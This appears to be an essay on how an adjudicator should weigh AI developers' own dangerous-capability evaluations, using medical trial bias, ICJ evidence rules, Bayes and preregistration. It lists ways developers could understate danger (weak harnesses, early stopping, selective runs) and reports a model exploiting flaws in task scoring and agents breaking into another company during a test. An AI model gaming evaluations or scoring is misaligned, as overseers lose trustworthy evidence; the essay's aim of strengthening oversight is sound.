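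The experiment shows that doctors discount, but it can't show that they discount too much, because an invented drug has no true effect to check them against. It may also overstate the habit, because the doctors knew that the study was about funding disclosures. According to a summary from NEJM, the industry label also disclosed that the lead author had financial ties to the company, so some of the distrust may have been of the author. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, another randomised experiment, used summaries of real trials and found that naming the funder did not significantly change general practitioners' confidence.

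Some doctors defended the sceptics. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on NEJM's blog, argues that a company can swap the main outcome or pick a weaker comparator and still have a large, randomised, blinded trial. A short summary would not reveal either problem. Sterne finds faults in much the same places. If he is right, a reader who has only the summary and no time to search is not obviously irrational to mark down good and bad trials alike, but this is a poor policy for an adjudicator, who can demand the rest of the file.

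Reviewers with more time have gone further than the doctors did. Hróbjartsson, in *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, cites a review that rated every industry trial at high risk of bias. It ended up giving all 131 of its trials that rating, which therefore couldn't help anyone choose between them, and it graded the evidence as very low quality. He contrasts it with a review of antidepressants that found no substantial difference by funder and rated the evidence differently for different comparisons. Roughly three in ten Cochrane reviews counted funding as a bias in some form, even though Cochrane had declined to add it to the checklist.

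### How much control the funder had

TACIT, the tool in Hróbjartsson's title, takes a middle course by having reviewers examine what the funder did. Bero and Sterne both sat on the working group that developed it. In the draft he presents, a reviewer checks whether someone with an important conflict of interest had an important role in a trial's design, its conduct, or its analysis and reporting. Such roles would include writing the protocol, deciding which patients to exclude, running the statistics and drafting the paper. If so, the reviewer records "notable concern" for that stage and explains why.

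Reviewers use a notable concern about conflicts of interest to decide where to look for bias in a trial, but the concern does not itself lower the trial's rating. Lundh, Boutron and colleagues suggest in *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* that reviewers also pool the results with and without the trials that raise such a concern. An adjudicator could likewise assess an AI model with and without the reports that raise one. If the model falls on the same side of the threshold either way, the adjudicator doesn't need to settle how biased the developer is. Cochrane encourages reviewers to use a version of TACIT that has not yet been formally published, so there is little experience of how well it works.

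For an AI evaluation, the questions about control might look like this:

| Decision | What to ask | How a developer could get a low danger score |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Who wrote or selected them, and who could drop some afterwards? | Leave out the areas where the model is strongest |
| Harness | Who set the tools, the memory and the number of attempts? | Use a plain setup in which the model loses track of long tasks |
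| Stopping point | Who decided when to stop, and were scores still rising? | Stop while the score is below the threshold |
| Text | Who wrote the report, and who could change or block it? | Describe a score just under the threshold as "limited" ability |

The answers to these questions can reverse the ranking that a reader would get from the name on the cover. Suppose an outside firm runs the developer's own tasks in the developer's harness for the five days the developer allows, and the developer approves the text. In another test, the developer's staff run tasks that a government institute wrote, and the institute also sets the harness and stopping rule and publishes the scores. The developer made all four decisions in the first test and none of them in the second. It still supplied the model for the second test, so someone should check that it was the version the developer means to release.

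The approach is less useful for an ordinary self-report, where the developer made every decision. Every row then raises a concern, and the adjudicator is back to judging by source. The approach helps most when the developer made only some of the decisions, and it gives a developer something specific to hand over if it wants its results to carry more weight.

Judging the method also depends on knowing who did what. *Characteristics of funding of clinical trials* examined 171 funded trials and found that only half of the funding statements described the funder's role. Of 54 statements that named a non-profit source, 26 omitted support from a company. Medicine has had decades to develop disclosure rules, so an adjudicator should expect worse disclosure in AI reports and ask directly who did what.

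### The developers' own case

The AI developer OpenAI makes a similar argument about its own field in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). It argues that a score means little until readers know what claim the test was meant to support and how the testers checked that the result was valid. Most of the paper's examples are errors unrelated to anyone's stake in the result.

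When the AI Security Institute tested models on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. Stopping at 10 million would have understated the danger, whoever was running the test. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or scoring, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

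The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that internal teams know their systems deeply and that outside tests can complement internal ones but not replace them. It also notes that few outside organisations can run such tests rigorously and securely.

I think the developers are right that independence is no substitute for skill. An outside tester with a weak harness underestimates a model's ability, just as a developer that wants a low score does, and an adjudicator who trusted the tester because it was independent would be worse off. But the people who best know how to draw out a model's full ability also best know which steps to skip if they don't want to find it.

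The comparison with drug companies is weaker here too. Lima and colleagues attribute some of the rigour of industry trials to the scrutiny companies expect from regulators when they apply for approval. AI developers have had much less reason to expect such scrutiny, since even the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026.

OpenAI's list of what a report should contain is a good start for judging method. It covers the claim, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation and the checks on validity. It leaves out who made each choice, who could edit the text, and what other runs took place, which is where Sterne and TACIT would look for the effects of an interest. OpenAI also gives outside testers guidance on elicitation and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own harness. This probably makes their tests better at finding dangerous abilities,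 but it also gives OpenAI a part in choosing the harness, a choice the adjudicator asks about.

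## The case for weighing evidence by the direction of the interest

A developer's part in choosing the harness matters more when the result favors the developer. If an outside tester uses the setup that OpenAI recommends, OpenAI's influence is a reason to doubt a finding that the model is harmless, but hardly a reason to doubt a finding that it is dangerous. The third view of interested evidence generalizes this and gives extra weight to an admission against interest, a statement that harms the party who makes it.

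The International Court of Justice, which decides legal disputes between states, has had to apply the rule in cases where nearly everyone who knew the facts worked for one of the governments involved. Someone judging AI capabilities would often be in the same position.

### What officials concede

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for supporting the contras, a rebel army, and for mining its ports. The United States contested the Court's jurisdiction, lost, and took no part in the rest of the case. The judges had to establish the facts of a secret operation with only Nicaragua participating.

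According to the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (1986), courts generally find testimony more credible at first sight when the witness has nothing to gain or lose, or when it goes against the interest of the party giving it. Ministers from the two governments in the case had given sworn or written accounts that contradicted each other. The judges didn't accuse any of them of lying, but reasoned that a minister whose country is in court over an armed conflict will probably avoid saying anything that could hurt its case. They kept the parts of each minister's evidence that harmed his own side or that nobody disputed, and treated the rest with "great reserve".

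An adjudicator could divide a developer's report in the same way and trust the account of a model breaking into a test network more than the developer's reasons for not worrying.

The Court also held that public statements by senior officials can amount to admissions, but it looked closely at how much each one conceded. In October 1983, nine days after an attack on oil tanks in the port of Corinto, a reporter asked President Reagan about the CIA's role in such raids. He defended covert action in general and declined to comment on specific operations. The judges treated this as an admission that the United States had something to do with the attack, but not that American personnel had taken part directly. They needed other evidence, including press reports quoting administration sources, to find that American agents had helped to plan and direct the raids.

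Nicaragua went further and argued that the United States had in effect confessed by claiming to have acted in defence of El Salvador. The Court disagreed, because the United States had never listed the acts it was defending. Its claim showed that some of the activities were American, but not which ones.

The Court was less ready to accept statements that helped the speaker's side. Reagan had said on television that the rebels themselves planted the "homemade mines" in the ports. The Court also had a statement from the US Senate, according to which the CIA's director had told the Senate's intelligence committee that Reagan approved the mining. The Court found that Reagan had authorised it. The judges did not explain how they weighed one statement against the other, but their finding is what one would expect under the rule.

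### Papers written for the dispute

In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the International Court of Justice considered when and why a document was produced, as well as whom it helped. The judges said they would be cautious with material that was prepared specially for the case by a party or came from a single source. They preferred evidence produced at the time of the events by people with direct knowledge of them.

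The Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Uganda of invading it in 1998 and of joining an airborne assault on Kitona, a base some 1,800 km from Uganda's border. As evidence of Uganda's part in the assault, Congo offered an interview with an airline pilot. One of its security services had conducted the interview more than three years after the events and about 20 months after Congo started the case. Uganda replied with an affidavit, also written for the case, in which its army's chief of staff said that Congo held no Ugandan prisoners of war. The Court was sceptical of both. It also noted that Congo itself had described the attackers as Rwandan in documents from the time, including a letter to the UN Security Council. It concluded that Congo had not proved Uganda took part in the assault.

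The same approach hurt Uganda elsewhere. The commander of its forces in Congo had testified under oath to a Ugandan judicial inquiry about "the capture of Beni" on 7 August 1998, and the judges adopted his date. Uganda dated its troops' arrival in the town of Gemena to December 1998, and Congo dated it to July 1999. The Court accepted Uganda's date, noting that the discrepancy did not favour Uganda's case, since the earlier date put its troops deep inside Congo sooner. According to the International Court of Justice's press release on the case, Uganda had violated the principle against the use of force.

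For an AI model, the material prepared for the case would be the safety report that a developer writes for the adjudicator or the public. The material from the time of testing would be the logs of each test run and the messages staff sent each other when they saw the scores. The judges in the Nicaragua case pointed out that many press reports can derive from one original, and then have no more value as evidence than that original. Likewise, twenty articles that repeat a developer's success rate count as one piece of evidence.

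Parties can still dispute whether a document goes against a party's interest. In *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka*, Kateka complained that the Court had not been even-handed. Uganda had relied on more than 140 documents to show that Sudan was helping Uganda's enemies in Congo, and the majority dismissed them as news reports of varying reliability. Kateka thought the Court should have considered treating them as statements against Congo's interest, because Congo itself had filed them. The majority could answer that a party can file a newspaper article without vouching for everything in it. By the rule Kateka wanted the Court to apply, his own complaint should also be discounted somewhat, because it favors Uganda, which chose him for the bench.

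### When one side controls the evidence

In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters between Albania and Corfu. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, and the judges never found out. The remaining question was whether Albania had known about them, and most of the evidence on that was in Albania.

The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* rejects the argument that a state must know whatever happens in its own waters. Control over a place does not shift the burden of proof. But because that control can prevent the injured state from getting direct proof, the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

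Some of the evidence came from Albania's behaviour. It had watched the strait so closely that its coastal guns fired towards British cruisers in May 1946. When British ships swept up the minefield that November, Albania protested about the sweepers but not about whoever had mined its waters, and it opened no inquiry. The physical evidence came from the Court's experts, who calculated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area and passed within about 500 metres of the coast. On a moonless night the experts had an unlit boat sail past one of the lookout posts, and observers there saw and heard it clearly. By eleven votes to five, the Court held Albania responsible for the explosions, because nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge.

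Albania had stressed its vigilance in diplomatic notes and at the Security Council while asserting control over its waters. Those statements helped it at the time but later made its claim of ignorance hard to believe. A developer that markets a model as an expert at finding software flaws could face the same problem if it later tells an adjudicator that the model is far below a cyber threshold.

The dissenters thought the majority had inferred too much. *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov* doubted that indirect evidence of this sort could make one state responsible to another. Judge Zoričić pointed out that Albania had a new government with no experience of international practice, so its odd behaviour might mean little. He added that the experts had assumed normal lookouts and weather on a night that nobody could date. Both of Zoričić's objections would apply to a young AI company that had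 kept poor records of its tests.

An adverse inference is a conclusion that evidence a party withheld would have hurt its case. The Court could have drawn one against Britain, which cited naval secrecy when the Court asked for the warships' naval orders and it refused to produce them. The judges declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal that the events did not support.

Silence thus counted against Albania and not against Britain. The difference is defensible because a government that knew nothing of the mines would probably have protested when it learned of them, while a navy keeps its orders secret whether or not they are incriminating. The same distinction is useful for judging AI developers. A developer has a good reason to withhold the details of how its model breaks into networks, even if the model is below the threshold. It is much harder to think of an innocent reason for refusing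 to say how many times it ran the test.

### Why a party that cannot lie may have to speak

Economists have a theory of when a party's silence reveals what it is withholding. The basic version assumes that a party may stay silent or be vague but cannot say anything false, because the decision-maker can check its claims.

Suppose that a developer's test score is 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60%, all equally likely, and that the developer wants the adjudicator to believe it is as low as possible. If the adjudicator takes silence to mean the average, 35%, a developer with a score of 10, 20 or 30% does better by publishing. Silence then means 40, 50 or 60%, with an average of 50%, so a developer with 40% publishes too. That leaves 50 and 60%, with an average of 55%, so a developer with 50% also publishes. Only a developer with 60% gains nothing by publishing, so the adjudicator can read silence as 60%.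 A vague report doesn't help the developer either, for the same reason. If it reports "no more than 50%", a sceptical adjudicator assumes 50%.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional belief that competition between interested parties brings out the truth. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker reasons strategically, understands the issues and knows what each party wants. If the decision-maker lacks that skill or knowledge, competition is generally not enough. The most relevant exception here is when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side then wants to show what the other wants to hide.

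Several of the assumptions fail for AI, most importantly the assumption that the adjudicator can verify claims. Repeating one working attack in front of witnesses proves that a model can carry it out, but no number of failed attempts proves that it can't, because a better harness or more attempts might have succeeded. An adjudicator can therefore verify that a model is above a threshold much more easily than that it is below, and before a release the developer usually wants to claim that it is below.

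The theory also requires the adjudicator to know what the developer wants. In the example, the adjudicator could read silence as a score of 60% only because the developer wanted a low score. A developer that wants to impress customers will keep quiet about its low scores, so the adjudicator should read its silence as 10%. An adjudicator who doesn't know which motive is stronger cannot interpret the silence.

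The adjudicator also can't always know that a result exists. Suppose there are twelve developers. Six have one each of the scores in the example, and the other six never ran the test and can't prove it. If the developers with 50% and 60% stay silent along with the six that never tested, the silent group's average expected score is (6 × 35 + 50 + 60) / 8 = 40%. Both developers would rather be taken for 40% than publish, so they stay silent. With the earlier 45% threshold, an adjudicator would clear two models that scored above it. A legal duty to run the test and keep the results would remove the excuse of having no result to publish.

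Even a well-informed adjudicator has to be free to assume the worst, and a regulator that carries the burden of proof may not have that freedom, as Britain's experience with Albania suggests.

Opposed interests help only if the party that wants to reveal the danger has the evidence. When Wyeth wanted to show that its antidepressant was better than Prozac, it could run trials of both. A rival AI developer can't test a model that another company hasn't released. It also may not want a finding against the competitor, since its own next model would face the same threshold. Safety campaigners would gladly publish the evidence but seldom have it.

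Parties can also lie. In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico proposes an economic model in which the cost of producing evidence depends on how the party has behaved. He is more interested in deterring bad conduct than in finding the truth, but cost is also a useful test of AI capability evidence. A low danger score costs little to produce whether or not the AI model is dangerous. A working attack on a previously unknown software flaw costs much less for a company with a capable model than for one that has to hire human experts and pass off their work as the model's.

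### What an admission is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the direction of an interest can matter. The example below uses invented numbers and treats each report as a verdict of "above" or "below" the threshold, to avoid pooling several success rates.

Suppose the adjudicator starts with a 30% probability that a model is above the threshold. In 1,000 such cases, 300 models are above and 700 are below. A neutral tester who is right 90% of the time will say "below" for 30 of the 300 and 630 of the 700. After hearing "below", the adjudicator should put the probability that the model is above at 30/660, or 4.5%. After hearing "above", the probability should be 270/340, or 79%.

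Now suppose the report comes from a developer that wants a low finding. This developer reports "below" in 60% of cases when the model is above the threshold, and in 95% of cases when the model is below it. A third developer also reports "below" in 60% of cases when the model is above the threshold, but it reports "above" in 30% of cases when the model is below, because that claim helps sales.

| Who reports | Says "above" when the model is above | Says "above" when the model is below | Probability that the model is above, after "below" | Probability that the model is above, after "above" |
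|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tester | 90% | 10% | 4.5% | 79% |
| Developer that wants a low finding | 40% | 5% | 21% | 77% |
| Developer that also gains from a high finding | 40% | 30% | 27% | 36% |

If a developer wants a low finding, its finding of "below" is much less reassuring than a neutral tester's would be, but its finding of "above" is almost as informative. An adjudicator who discounted both findings equally would throw away good evidence whenever the developer reported "above".

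Greater reluctance makes an admission stronger evidence only if it reduces false admissions by a larger proportion than true ones. An admission's value depends on the ratio between the rates of true and false admissions. This ratio is 8 to 1 for the developer that wants a low finding, close to the neutral tester's 9 to 1. If the developer instead said "above" in 10% of cases when the model was above and in 5% of cases when it was not, an admission would leave the probability that the model is above at 46%.

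For the developer that also gains from a high finding, the ratio is only 4 to 3. Its report of "above" raises the adjudicator's probability from 30% to 36%, so the apparent admission is very weak evidence. An adjudicator who thinks the two kinds of developer are equally likely should average their rates of false admission. The average is 17.5%, so uncertainty about the motive alone lowers the probability from 77% to about 49%.

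These rates would also change once developers knew how the adjudicator used them. If every "above" led to a ban and a "below" had no consequences, developers would report "above" less often, or stop running the tests most likely to produce that result. They might also concede a lesser danger to look candid about a greater one. The adjudicator can partly counter this by punishing concealment more heavily than the finding itself.

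### Admission or advertisement: GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Critical is the level above High in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own scheme for classifying dangerous abilities.

There is a good case for reading this as an admission, because the designation had drawbacks for OpenAI. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that by August, when OpenAI would say only that it could not rule out the Critical level, it had already paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. The Corfu judges gave weight to this kind of evidence,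 because a company that behaves as if its model were dangerous probably believes it. The announcement also came about seven weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, when regulators and politicians had good reason to use it against OpenAI.

The statement also works as an advertisement. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, and its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), claimed that the model was state of the art in cybersecurity, among other fields. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI therefore meant to offer customers the ability behind the designation. A Critical rating might well impress investors too. By the end of the month, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from them at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according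 to a Bloomberg report that Reuters carried.

OpenAI may also have rated Astra "Critical" as a precaution. In February it had treated an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for that reason. After the Hugging Face break-in, rating Astra too low would have looked far worse than rating it too high. If "Critical" meant only that OpenAI could not show the model was below the threshold, OpenAI conceded less than if it had found the model was above it. The rating also uses OpenAI's own definition, so, as with the American plea of self-defence, the concession doesn't settle whether the model has crossed a different threshold set by somebody else.

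An adjudicator could look for several things that would separate these readings:

- **What the designation cost, and for how long.** If OpenAI kept the restrictions while customers were offering to pay for full access, that would support the admission. If it lifted them without better safeguards or new test results, the cost was small.
- **What staff wrote before the launch campaign.** Test logs and internal messages from July and August would be harder to explain as marketing than a statement from the week of release.
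- **Whether outsiders can watch the model do it.** A weak model can't find and exploit new flaws in front of witnesses, whatever its developer says about it.
- **Whether OpenAI repeats the claim where it hurts.** A company that announces "Critical" to the public and then argues to a regulator that its model is below an equivalent threshold has not admitted much.

The access limits are probably the best public evidence that the rating is an admission, because OpenAI gave up some use of the model by imposing them. But OpenAI may well have had both motives, in which case the adjudicator needs to know how often it gives such a rating to a model that doesn't deserve it. In the invented example, that rate accounted for the whole difference between 77% and 36%. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity, so there is no track record from which to estimate the rate.

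## The case for counting only results that were registered in advance and can be repeated

An adjudicator can set rules for how OpenAI produces its next results, even though it can't estimate how often OpenAI would wrongly rate a model Critical. The fourth view relies on such rules instead of guessing the size or direction of a bias. The developer must file its test plan with an outside body before it knows the results, report every result, and give someone else what they need to repeat the test. Only results that meet these conditions count, and they count in full no matter who produced them.

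Most of the evidence for this view comes from medicine, where Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of roughly zero in registered trials.

### Antidepressant trials that never reached the journals

To get a drug approved in the United States, a company has to report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA receives each trial's protocol before the trial starts, so the company can't hide a trial from it or quietly change what the trial measures. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues used FDA files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants to see what had reached the journals. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) did the same for 30 trials of four newer drugs.

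| | 12 older drugs, approved 1987 to 2002 | 4 newer drugs, approved 2008 to 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Unsuccessful trials that journals reported as unsuccessful | 4 of 37 | 7 of 15 |
| Average advantage over placebo, FDA data (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average advantage over placebo, journals (standard deviations) | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The older drugs looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data, and the newer ones about a fifth more effective. For the newer drugs, the gap disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, though those tend to be the doses that did well in trials.

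The averages hide differences between drugs that make a standard discount unreliable. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* examines the older drugs individually and reports that the effect in the FDA's data was 10% smaller than in the journals for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 41% smaller for nefazodone. Taking 25% off every published effect would have reduced fluoxetine's too much and nefazodone's too little. The two newest drugs in the 2022 study needed no discount, because journals had reported all their trials accurately.

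Turner and colleagues list a registry number for 22 of the 30 newer trials. All 22 appeared in a journal in some form, but six of the eight trials without a number never did. A registry number doesn't show when a company registered the trial, and the eight may differ from the rest in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that registration makes trials harder to leave unpublished.

### Heart trials before and after registration

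*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, only two (8%) did.

All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication. Registration required the investigators to name a main outcome, so they could not measure many things and choose the most flattering one afterwards. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart disease. If their investigators had been free to make that the main outcome, as many as 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have been reported as successes, almost exactly the same rate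 as in the earlier trials.

Companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials. Positive results therefore fell while interested parties were still involved, as the fourth view would predict.

Kaplan and Irvin say that their data can't show that registration caused the fall. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to detect, and the Institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. The dates raise another doubt. According to the study's list, 18 of the 25 later trials began receiving funds before 2000, the year the US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened, so their investigators could have registered before publishing but not before starting.

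In medicine, registration guards against false claims that a treatment has an effect, but a developer seeking to release an AI model usually wants to find that the model can't do something. Registration would stop the developer from publishing only the lowest of several scores, but the developer could still register a weak test, run it exactly as planned and report a low score. An adjudicator therefore has to set minimum standards for the plan as well as a filing date.

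### What full trial records changed

In 2001 a journal published Study 329, SmithKline Beecham's trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in depressed children, as evidence that the drug was safe and effective. A ghostwriter at a medical communications company had written every draft from a summary of the final study report, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*.

Researchers later obtained the original case report forms, which record what happened to each patient, for 34% of the 275 participants. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* reports that the researchers found harms listed in the wrong category, such as events under "mood lability" that belonged under the more serious "suicidality". They concluded that the trial had shown neither safety nor efficacy.

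A registered plan alone would not have exposed this, because the error was in how someone classified individual events. The equivalent record for an AI model is the log of every attempt. Suppose a model writes a working attack but saves it in the wrong folder, so the scoring program marks the attempt as a failure. A reader could find that mistake in the log but not in the success rate.

The evidence on the flu drug Tamiflu is less clear-cut. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, based their review on the manufacturers' full study reports, including those for unpublished trials, and on regulators' comments. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* reports general agreement that Tamiflu shortens symptoms by up to a day in otherwise healthy people. Cochrane's reviewers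 still disagreed with Roche-sponsored researchers about how it works. Nobody could settle from randomised trials whether it prevents severe illness, because there were no suitable trials to pool. Full records let outsiders check what a trial measured, but they can't settle a question that no trial tested. Likewise, complete logs of an AI model's attempts at one-hour tasks would reveal little about how it would do on tasks that take a week.

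### How registries fail

The FDA has more leverage than public registries because companies need its approval. Turner and colleagues report that the authorities had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected under the 2007 US law on reporting results. Many journals that officially require registration still publish trials that registered late or not at all. Hughes and colleagues found that, in the leading journals, industry-funded investigators posted their results far more often than others did.

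Even registered trials can be reported misleadingly. Two registered trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine failed on their main outcome. The published article pooled them and changed how it accounted for patients who dropped out, which gave a significant result. The abstract reported that result, but the article didn't disclose that each trial had failed until the fifth page of its results section. Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the original method and found no significant benefit.

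Anyone who compared the article with the original plan would have seen the switch, but someone has to make that comparison. Turner and colleagues favour Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and makes a preliminary decision to publish before the study begins. More than 300 journals offered this by 2021, though few leading medical ones did. An adjudicator of AI claims could similarly approve the test plan in advance and then check the results against it.

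### What a developer would have to file

Several groups have proposed parts of this approach for AI. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol in which evaluators file a time-stamped plan before collecting data and explain every departure from it in the final report. The plan can stay private. Two of the ten authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, which is the closest existing body to a working adjudicator, but this doesn't mean the Office has adopted the protocol.

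Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template for preregistering behavioural experiments on AI models. It covers the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the limits on computing and retries, and the history of pilot tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. They ask developers to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered those conditions beforehand.

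A registration for a capability evaluation could combine these proposals as follows:

| Item | What the developer files | Loophole it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A digital fingerprint of the exact model, and a list of the safeguards active during the test | Testing a weaker version than the one it releases |
| Task set | The tasks, or a sealed list of them, and the only grounds for excluding one | Dropping tasks as "faulty" once the model solves them |
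| Harness | The software, tools and prompts | Switching to a plainer setup after a high score |
| Elicitation budget | A minimum of staff time and computing, and a stopping rule | Stopping while the score is still low |
| Attempts | The number per task, and whether one success is enough | Reporting one attempt when five would have crossed the threshold |
| Scoring rule | The marking guide, the marker, and how refusals and crashes count | Marking more strictly after seeing the answers |
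| Cheating | A definition, and who reviews the logs for it | Discarding only the inconvenient successes |
| Threshold | The scores that would mean "above", "below" and "undecided" | Choosing the meaning of a score afterwards |
| Reporting | All pilot tests so far, and a duty to report every run, including abandoned ones | Publishing the lowest score |

The rule for counting refusals can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. Suppose a model solves 36 of 100 tasks and refuses 20. It scores 36% if refusals count as failures and 45%, the threshold in the earlier hypothetical case, if the tester leaves them out.

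How to score cheating is harder to settle in advance. METR's lower estimate for GPT-5.4 excludes successes that exploited flaws in the tasks or scoring. That makes sense if the aim is to measure how much work a model can do properly. But if the threshold concerns breaking into computers, a model that exploits a flaw in the scoring software may have demonstrated that ability. The plan should therefore require scores with and without these successes and state which one determines whether the model meets the threshold.

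#### Making a weak test fail

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that testers should agree on thresholds while they design an evaluation, not while they run it. Testers can also choose a decision rule that penalises a developer for testing too little. Suppose they plan to clear a model only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its score lies below 45%. If it scores 30% on 84 tasks, the interval reaches about 40%, so the model passes. If it scores 32% on 25 tasks, the interval reaches about 50%, so the result is "undecided" and the developer has to run more tasks.

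This doesn't help with poor elicitation, which can give a precise but misleadingly low score. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that evaluators implicitly assume a model is unlikely to be dangerous if they couldn't get it to do well on their stand-in tasks. A stopping rule can test that assumption. For example, the developer might have to keep doubling the computing budget until a doubling raises the score by less than 2 percentage points. If the developer runs out of money before then, the result would again be "undecided".

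#### Why every run has to count

Suppose a model's true success rate is 50%, and the developer tests it on 84 randomly chosen tasks. The model has about a 16% chance of scoring below 45%. If the developer can run the test ten times with fresh tasks and choose which score to publish, the chance that at least one score falls below 45% is about 83% (1 − 0.84^10). An adjudicator who sees all ten scores will probably find an average close to 50%.

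Unreported runs are a bigger danger in AI than in medicine. A drug trial takes months and needs patients and doctors, so a company would struggle to run one in secret first. Vaccaro points out that another run with an AI model can take seconds and cost pennies. She simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether AI models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number sway an estimate. The results ranged from a strong effect in one direction to a strong effect in the other. A developer could likewise try dozens of harnesses in private and register the one with the lowest score.

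Carro and colleagues suggest that outside feedback on a plan discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes that invalidate the rehearsal. An adjudicator could also add tasks that the developer has never seen. Vaccaro's pilot history helps only if the developer fills it in honestly, so leaving runs out should carry a penalty.

#### How little of this developers publish today

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric examined, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside party both reported a result, the outside party supplied the settings in 16.6% of cases and the developer in none.

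The same framework includes a field for pre-registration. A funding pitch, *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*, says that Reuel and colleagues found this field empty for all 635 benchmarks. The pitch seeks funding for a tool to fill this gap. An empty field also doesn't prove that nobody had a plan, since the researchers drew on public documents and a plan can be private. Still, an adjudicator who applied the strict rule today would have to exclude nearly all the evidence in the file. The decision would then depend on whether the developer or the regulator bears the burden of proof.

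### What it takes to repeat a test

The easiest check is to grade the existing logs again, much as researchers did with the case report forms from Study 329. This can catch bad grading, but not a poor harness or an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

Running the test again requires the same model. Vaccaro notes that a provider may change a model's behaviour while keeping its name, so the developer should keep a frozen copy of the trained parameters, along with the harness and settings. The computing can also be expensive. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the highest budget in the simulated-network tests that OpenAI describes, five attempts at each of 84 tasks would use up to 42 billion tokens.

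Repeating a test honestly won't give exactly the same score. If two testers each draw 84 tasks at random from the same pool, and each score has a standard error of 5 points, their scores can differ by about 14 points by chance alone (1.96 × √(5² + 5²)). The plan should state in advance how large a gap counts as a failure to repeat. Otherwise, the developer can dismiss a 20-point gap as noise, or a critic can treat a 10-point gap as proof of manipulation.

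Some tasks are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement. They also accept that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders repeat a test if the model, harness or tasks are private. The remaining option is for the adjudicator's own testers to work inside the developer's systems, as the Commission's rules allow. Few results get even a basic independent check. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had results from only one party.

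#### Proving a result without revealing the model or the tasks

A developer can keep its plan secret until after the test and still prove that it wrote the plan beforehand. Before the test, it runs the plan through a hash function, which turns a file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly find a different file that gives the same string, so when the developer publishes the plan after the test, anyone can hash it and check that the strings match. The plan should contain some random characters, because otherwise an outsider could guess at likely plans and hash each one until a string matched.

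Sealing a plan proves that it existed, but not that it was the only one. A developer could seal 50 plans with 50 different harnesses and later open only the one that gave the lowest score. The registry therefore has to count each developer's sealed plans and require the developer to open all of them.
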